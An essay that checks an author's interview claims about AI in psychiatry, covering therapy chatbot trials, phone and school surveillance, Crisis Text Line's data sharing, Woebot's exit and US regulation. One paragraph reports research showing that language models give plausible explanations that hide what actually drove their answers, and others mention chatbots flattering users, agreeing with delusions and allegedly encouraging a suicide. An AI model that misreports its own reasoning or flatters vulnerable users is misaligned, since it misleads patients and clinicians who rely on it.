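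Two narrower analyses are less encouraging. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* finds an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten trials and almost no effect on anxiety across eight. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* finds an effect of 0.46 on depression across 11 trials, but the margin of error includes zero.

The evidence would have supported a more modest claim by Oberhaus. Chatbots probably relieve mild or moderate depression for a few weeks, but researchers know much less about their effects after that.

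### As good as a therapist

Oberhaus tended to conflate whether a chatbot is better than nothing with whether it is as good as a human therapist. He asked why nobody could show him that a chatbot is "at least as good as a human therapist" just before he dismissed "better than nothing". Matching a therapist is a much harder test, and a trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can't show whether the chatbot passes it. According to Fast Feed's summary, bots like Therabot are as effective as human therapists, but no therapists took part in the trial. The claim comes from comparing Therabot's results with those of other trials, which had different patients.

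*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* cites a direct comparison, a four-week trial in which Woebot was "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. But the review gives no effect size for the comparison and notes that the trial reported no significance testing.

JAMA Network Open published a larger comparison in April 2026. Distressed university students used a conversational AI platform or attended face-to-face group therapy, and after 12 weeks the AI users had lower anxiety, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But group therapists divide their time among several people, so the result doesn't show how the platform would compare with individual therapy.

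*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) describes a Swedish study of one part of a therapist's job, giving feedback. The 263 participants worked through an online CBT course and received feedback from either a human or an AI. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written it and misled others. Participants expected more from a human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026).

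Ward had suggested to Oberhaus that therapy works only if people feel truly heard, and Laporte replied that we know a machine doesn't hear anyone. The Swedish result suggests this may matter less than they thought, at least for written feedback. But a psychologist reviewed everything the AI wrote, so the result is evidence for supervised AI, not for an app used on its own.

Oberhaus told the hosts that CBT lends itself well to being "implemented in an algorithm". *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports a trial by Limbic, a British company, in which 227 people each had one text-based session and raters scored Limbic's AI above licensed therapists. The raters judged the quality of the session, not whether people recovered. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that found chatbots remarkably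 empathetic but inconsistent at fitting CBT techniques to the individual. Oberhaus may be right about CBT's standard exercises, but choosing the right one for a particular person seems harder.

The trials also provide little evidence about patients like Laporte's daughter. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. A flattering chatbot could hurt those people most, for instance by agreeing with a delusion. Nobody knows how often that happens. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that lists 22 types of harm from chatbots but can't establish how common the main problems are.

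### Why the software collects everything

Martineau asked Oberhaus to explain the "psychiatric surveillance economy". Oberhaus credited the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from data about people's behaviour. He described psychiatry as a new area of surveillance capitalism.

In Oberhaus's account, monitoring starts with the problem he had described to Beals, that clinicians know little about a patient's life between appointments. Some of the "digital exhaust" from the patient's phone might reveal a coming crisis, but nobody knows which part. A company that wants to find out has to record everything all the time and look for whatever matches a diagnosis. It also needs data from healthy people for comparison, which is why Oberhaus thinks the subject concerns people who have never seen a therapist.

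Searching this way easily produces false leads. Suppose a company tracks 200 signals, none of which has anything to do with depression. If it tests each one at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look like signs of depression by chance. Testing those ten on new patients would rule out most of them. Until a company does that, it has little reason to believe what it finds, though it still has a reason to keep collecting data.

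Oberhaus's example was Mindstrong, which launched in 2017 with a plan for a "digital biomarker" based on how people type and scroll, according to Ravindranath (2023), a reporter for the health news site STAT. Oberhaus told the hosts that Thomas Insel launched the company after leaving Google, and that it raised $100 million, was the best-capitalised start-up in history, and shut down in 2023 without saying why.

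Several details are inaccurate. MobiHealthNews' *Mindstrong sells tech assets to SonderMind, shuts down operations* dates the company to 2014 and Insel's arrival to 2017, though he is often called a co-founder. The $100 million was a single funding round, and the total was $160 million. That total was nowhere near a record, since Olive, another failed health start-up, raised more than $800 million, according to Rock Health's *Shaken and stirred*.

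Oberhaus was right about the year Mindstrong closed. Early in 2023, the company filed to lay off 128 employees and close its California office, and SonderMind, which matches people with therapists, bought its technology, as MedTech Dive reported. He guessed that Mindstrong didn't close "because of how well it worked". That's plausible, but funding for digital health was collapsing, and Mindstrong had by then added online therapy for people with serious mental illness, so the business could have failed even if its science was sound. Still, a proven biomarker would presumably have helped it find investors.

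Another company, Kintsugi, spent seven years developing AI to detect depression and anxiety from speech. It has since shut down after failing to get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, according to Hart in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*. Kintsugi released its technology for others to use, so researchers can test it.

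### The digital asylum

Ward asked whether the "asylum" in the book's subtitle meant warehousing people with digital tools instead of helping them. Oberhaus said yes and explained the history. Before the 19th century, people with mental illness often ended up in prisons or hidden from society. Reformers then tried to turn asylums into places of healing. He said this went very well for a few decades, until asylums received more patients than they could treat and went back to simply holding them.

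Oberhaus thought the number of patients in US asylums had peaked in the 1930s, and told the hosts to check this. It peaked in 1955, when state and county mental hospitals held about 559,000 people. The later date supports his argument, because it means the overcrowding went on for longer than he said.

Comparing monitoring software to asylums is most useful as a warning about good intentions. Like asylums, the software starts as a way to help, and institutions install it on the computers of people who have little say, such as schoolchildren and office workers. The comparison is less accurate as a description, because asylums locked people up and took away their legal rights, and an algorithm on a laptop does neither. Asylums also broke down because they ran out of room and staff. Software can monitor a million people almost as easily as a thousand, but there are then too few people to respond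 to the alerts.

### Suicide detection on Facebook and in schools

Oberhaus told the hosts that anyone in the US who uses Facebook has a suicide-detection algorithm watching them, but that the EU had banned it over privacy. Facebook expanded such a system in 2017 and left out the EU, where there was no specific ban but privacy law restricts the use of health data. When the hosts asked whether the system works, Oberhaus answered that nobody knows, because the company doesn't publish the data. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't measure how many of them were in danger or how many people the system missed.

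Schools have the same problem on a smaller scale. Laporte mentioned that his town has two school nurses for 1,500 students. If three of those students were in real danger, and a program caught all three while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others, the nurses would get about 78 alerts, 75 of them false. That might be acceptable if a false alarm led to a five-minute chat with the student. It would be much harder to justify if it led to a police visit, or if the nurses started to ignore the alerts.

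Figures are scarce. In August 2025 the Associated Press analysed ten months of alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, from Gaggle, a program that scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Staff thought the remaining several hundred were worth following up, but the figures don't show how many students came to less harm as a result.

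More than 80 Cincinnati schools used Clairity, an app that analysed counselling sessions to judge students' suicide risk. Its developer had received nearly $1 million in research funding. The Cincinnati Enquirer found a lack of evidence that the app had helped prevent youth suicide, and two months later the company had left its office and taken down its website, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*.

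Oberhaus said that questioning these programs can sound like "advocating for children killing themselves", since anyone can reply that the software might save one life. He accepts that as a moral argument but doesn't think it justifies making everyone take part when nobody knows whether that child would have been safe anyway. He also suspects that companies with good results would publicise them. Their silence doesn't prove that the software fails, because suicide is so rare that even an honest company would need data from very many schools to show an effect. But schools are already using the software, and his request for evidence is much more appropriate here than it was for chatbots.

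## Privacy, regulation and what patients and clinicians should demand

Oberhaus said in June that he was not telling people to stop using chatbots, and that some people definitely benefit from them, which he thought was "fantastic". He wants more from the companies that build psychiatric AI and the psychiatrists who rely on it, and a little more caution from everyone else.

Nearly all the detail comes from the two interviews with full transcripts. Oberhaus also spoke to the Utah radio station KPCW for *Is AI running the asylum?* (2025) in January, before the book was out, and to the Australian programme *All in the Mind* in April. The published descriptions of both conversations are short and contain no demands.

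### What he asks, and of whom

The hardest demand is that developers publish evidence that their product works, is safe and improves on the care people already have. Laporte objected that such data is hard to produce, and Oberhaus agreed. Still, the Dartmouth team produced some for Therabot, which VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes as the first generative chatbot with such data.

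Safety is harder to demonstrate than benefit. Only about 105 people used Therabot during that trial. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of that size would have roughly a 10% chance of including even one case, so someone has to keep tracking harms after release. According to InSight+ (2025), nobody routinely monitors or reports harm from chatbots. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew because it gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders. Researchers had tested an earlier version that could only give pre-written replies, but the supplier later added generative AI. A good trial result may therefore not apply to later versions of a product.

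Oberhaus thinks clinicians should not act on a recommendation they can't explain. He told Beals that a psychiatrist who relies on an algorithm without being able to say how it reached its conclusion is making an "irresponsible recommendation." He was thinking of radiology, where he said doctors had begun to trust the software over their own judgement because it so often outperforms them.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. A radiologist may eventually find out from a biopsy that the software was wrong. Psychiatrists have no equivalent test, so they could go on trusting a bad tool for much longer.

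Oberhaus asks less of users, who he says should read "what's on the tin", meaning what they can expect from a tool, its risks and its limits. But this advice only works if that information is available. Antidepressants come with a leaflet of side effects that the manufacturer had to investigate, while a chatbot's users can read only what the company decided to tell them.

### An algorithm with a psychiatrist's obligations

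Oberhaus's central standard is that nobody should deploy an algorithm in psychiatry unless it can meet the obligations of a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who makes a diagnosis or prescribes a drug has to tell the patient why, and the patient can then argue or see someone else. Psychiatrists must also keep what they hear confidential, and they are legally responsible if they cause harm.

Oberhaus admitted that nobody has worked out who is responsible when an algorithm's advice hurts someone. In June he mentioned a young man who had killed himself after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He believed that the American Psychological Association was asking the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to find out who was at fault, but the association had actually complained about chatbots posing as therapists. The 14-year-old boy's mother raised the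 question of fault in a lawsuit, which Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was at fault.

The demand for reasons is the most problematic. In the same answer to Beals, Oberhaus conceded that an algorithm is in many ways a black box, and that "maybe that is just something we have to take as a given". If so, his standard rules out nearly every recent system, including any chatbot that runs on a large language model. That is much stricter than his answer in June, when Laporte asked whether AI could be used safely for therapy and he gave "an optimistic kind of yes".

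A developer could avoid the problem by building a model whose workings people can understand. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* gives the example of a decision tree, which works like a flowchart, and reports that such models lose little or no accuracy in clinical settings. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend understandable models even where they are less accurate, because a prediction helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly. Such a model could suit a program that predicts relapse from a dozen facts about a patient, but it suits open-ended conversation much less well. Although Oberhaus's barber preferred ChatGPT, the 2017 version of Woebot would have come close to meeting Oberhaus's demand for reasons because it followed a decision tree.

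The other option is to keep the black-box model and add a second program that explains its outputs. The philosopher Boris Babic told Proto (2021) that requiring explanations is "not going to be an effective" way to settle ethical and legal concerns. He and his colleagues had warned in the journal Science that these explanations can mislead people because they only approximate what the model did.

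A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues supports Oberhaus. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases, sometimes with help from a deliberately biased model. The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Adding explanations, which should have exposed the bias, reduced the loss to 9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

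Another problem is that language models will produce a reason for any answer, whether or not it is the real one. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to new questions, and produced plausible justifications that never mentioned the pattern. A chatbot could therefore appear to meet Oberhaus's standard without telling the patient how it actually reached its answer.

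### Can psychiatrists explain themselves?

Human therapists are not fully transparent either. In Psychiatric Times' *How Will AI Integrate Into Psychiatry Long-Term?*, the psychiatrist Hans Eriksson describes the trained therapist as using a kind of "hidden algorithm". The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, for example, and still don't know exactly why it helps.

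But a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can tell the patient that he has had two manic episodes, that trials show lithium makes another less likely, that he will need regular blood tests, and that there are other drugs if he can't tolerate it. None of this explains what lithium does in the brain, but it gives him something to question. That is most of what Oberhaus wanted from an explanation, judging by how he described the conversation between psychiatrist and patient.

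A black-box tool could meet this weaker standard. The clinician would need to know how often the tool had been right about similar patients, and have her own reasons for agreeing with it. This seems fairer than asking her to explain how the algorithm "arrived at" its answer, since clinicians can prescribe lithium without explaining how it works. The standard works well for predictions that people can check later, such as a hospital admission, but badly for diagnosis, because the tool's track record then consists of agreement with earlier diagnoses that may be wrong. Oberhaus therefore has a good argument for insisting on reasons when a tool is used for diagnosis.

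### Where HIPAA stops

Oberhaus told Beals that many chatbots fall outside HIPAA because their makers market them as wellness products rather than medical devices. He was right that many do, but his explanation confuses two sets of rules. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data. It covers health insurers, most health providers and the contractors who handle data for them. The FDA decides separately whether a product is a medical device. A wellness app can come under HIPAA if a hospital supplies it to patients, while a company that sells an FDA-cleared app directly to the public may fall outside it.

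HIPAA doesn't protect what Oberhaus's barber types into ChatGPT. Other laws offer some protection. In 2023 the FTC made BetterHelp, an online therapy company, pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private.

That case also bears on an exchange in June, when Laporte noticed that Woebot's website said it complied with HIPAA and Oberhaus replied that the company did so only "because we're nice". Woebot may well have had no duty to promise compliance, but the FTC could have punished it for breaking that promise. The FTC would find it harder to act against a company that promised very little.

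### Crisis Text Line

Oberhaus's main example of a privacy failure was Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline shares data with own for profit raising ethics concerns*, the charity had exchanged 219 million messages since 2013 and claimed to have the world's largest mental health data set.

The charity's machine-learning software reads texters' opening messages and moves people who seem to be in immediate danger to the front of the queue, as a triage nurse would. The charity's data scientists found that the word "ibuprofen" was a much stronger sign than "suicide" that a texter would need an ambulance. A volunteer still answers everyone, so someone whose danger the software misses waits longer but isn't turned away.

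Oberhaus called this system "incredibly effective" but gave no figures. By the standard he applies to other companies, he should have asked for some, because a fast response doesn't prove that fewer people died.

He objected to the charity later giving a company, Loris.ai, access to data from the conversations, with identifying details removed. Nancy Lublin, the charity's founder and its chief executive at the time, also founded Loris, which launched in 2018 to teach businesses to handle difficult conversations and later sold customer service software. The charity took a stake in Loris. The charity's income in 2017 was only $2.6 million, and its board was worried about money.

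Silicon Republic reports that the charity gave texters a consent document and information about data sharing, but that critics doubted whether texters understood what they were agreeing to. Oberhaus therefore went too far when he told Beals that nobody who contacted the service had agreed to the data sharing or even knew about it. His complaint is reasonable if he meant that the consent wasn't worth much, because a person who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to study terms of service.

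He also placed the episode in the early pandemic, but the data sharing began before then, and the public learned of the arrangement later, from a Politico investigation on 28 January 2022. According to the charity's statement, quoted in a forum thread titled *Suicide hotline shares data with for profit spinoff*, Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

Three days after Politico's article, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* notes that the charity cited its "community's concerns". Deleting the data would not remove what Loris's software had already learned from it.

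The technology researcher danah boyd voted for the arrangement as a founding board member. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), she wrote that she would have been outraged too if she had not known the details. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes her conclusion: "I was wrong when I agreed to this relationship."

The charity had defended itself by quoting the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that once called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied in *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) that the praise came from a 2018 letter about sharing data with academics. EPIC had only talked to the charity about its policies and never reviewed its technical practices.

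Oberhaus was also sceptical, with good reason, that the data was anonymous. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex are enough to identify 87% of Americans. A long conversation about someone's family and school could contain far more clues. However, no one is known to have identified a texter from the Loris data.

Oberhaus said a psychiatrist who did what Crisis Text Line did would be in jail, or would at least lose their licence. Beals agreed, and said HIPAA forbids sharing patient information, "period". But HIPAA lets providers share and even sell data without asking patients, once they have removed identifying details by an approved method. A psychiatrist who sold properly anonymised notes might face an ethics complaint but probably not prison. So holding Crisis Text Line to a psychiatrist's legal obligations would have protected its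 texters less than Oberhaus assumed.

### Woebot

Oberhaus was shocked that anyone could download Woebot while its maker was running a trial for the FDA. He thought the company was selling an unregulated medical product and avoiding the rules by never calling it a therapist.

The FDA classifies a product mainly by what its maker says it is for. Since 2016, US law has excluded software from medical device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. An app that offers to help people "manage stress" can stay outside those rules, while an app with very similar conversations needs the FDA's permission if its maker says it treats depression. During the pandemic, the FDA also stopped enforcing some requirements for low-risk psychiatric apps. Drayson highlights this point from the book as a reason so many tools reached the public before their trials.

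He was not quite right that the product in the trial was the "exact same thing" as the one on Google Play. The company was seeking authorisation for WB001, an eight-week prescription programme for postnatal depression, and the free app was a separate product. The FDA had given WB001 "breakthrough" status in 2021, which speeds up a review but doesn't mean that a product works.

Woebot never got its authorisation, and the company shut down the app on 30 June 2025, less than four weeks after the interview. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mostly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said the agency had not worked out how to regulate the newer language models.

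This outcome is awkward for anyone who, like Oberhaus, wants more evidence. Woebot left the market after its maker had run trials and gone to the regulator, while people kept using ChatGPT as a therapist even though it had been through neither step for that use. A rule that applies only to companies that admit to offering treatment gives them a good reason to avoid describing their products that way.

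### The book's recommendations and the spoken ones

Oberhaus is more specific in print than in his interviews and talks. Drayson lists the recommendations from the book's chapter on better practice, and Oberhaus barely mentioned several of them when he spoke.

| Recommendation in the book | In the two full interviews |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Stressed in both, as a call for companies to show their data |
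| Explainable algorithms | Stressed in February, absent in June |
| Privacy and security commitments | Raised in both, mostly as complaints about HIPAA's limits |
| Accountability laws | Softened: he said responsibility was unclear and proposed no law |
| Open data | Omitted: he asked for results, not for access to the data behind them |
| AI registries | Omitted |

A registry is a public list of the AI systems that organisations use. Oberhaus missed an opportunity by leaving it out in June, when he spent so long on software that monitors students and office workers. Parents can't ask whether a school's program works if they don't know the school has one.

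He may have talked less about law because hosts asked him about chatbots rather than policy. But he had a chance to discuss it near the end of the June interview, when Ward said that somebody should impose standards on what was "a totally wild west". Oberhaus replied that he strongly agreed with Laporte, who had just recommended moving forward judiciously, and asked everyone to "take a beat".

### How the rules stand now

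Ward also raised the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Ward said it would stop states from regulating AI "in any way". That was a slight overstatement, because the bill exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, and President Trump signed the bill without it. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

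Illinois passed its law a month after the Senate vote. Nobody there may offer AI therapy, and licensed professionals may not let software make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist or detect clients' emotions. Professionals may use it for paperwork and to draft treatment plans that they then review. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation. The law meets Oberhaus's demand for someone answerable, because a licensed person must make the decisions. It goes further than he does by banning chatbot therapists even if trials show that they work. It probably does little about general chatbots that nobody sells as therapy.

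In 2025, Utah restricted the sale and sharing of what users tell mental health chatbots, which is close to the privacy Oberhaus wanted. California now requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and lets people sue over violations. From July 2027, those companies must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, which would supply a little of the safety data he asked for. The American Psychological Association told Scientific American that federal law could similarly require companies to report how often they detect suicidal thoughts, along with any known attempts or deaths.

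The FDA is the body best placed to demand evidence that a product works. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, when it had authorised none. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University, who specialises in digital health trials, told KFF Health News that the agency offers "no rigorous advice" on how to test chatbots. A spokesperson for the US health department replied that companies must show "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" before they can sell AI products covered by the agency's rules. That would satisfy two of Oberhaus's three tests, but it would not show that a product is better than existing care, because a device can pass without outperforming a human therapist. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, told Harvard Medicine that Congress could set standards for the FDA to apply.

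Families and users are trying to hold OpenAI responsible in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying he had misused the product. Seven more suits followed that November, some over suicides and others over delusions. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued in October 2026, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. If any of these suits succeeds, OpenAI will be held responsible for harm from a product it never called a therapist. A win would not by itself make OpenAI run a clinical trial or explain to users the reasons behind ChatGPT's advice.
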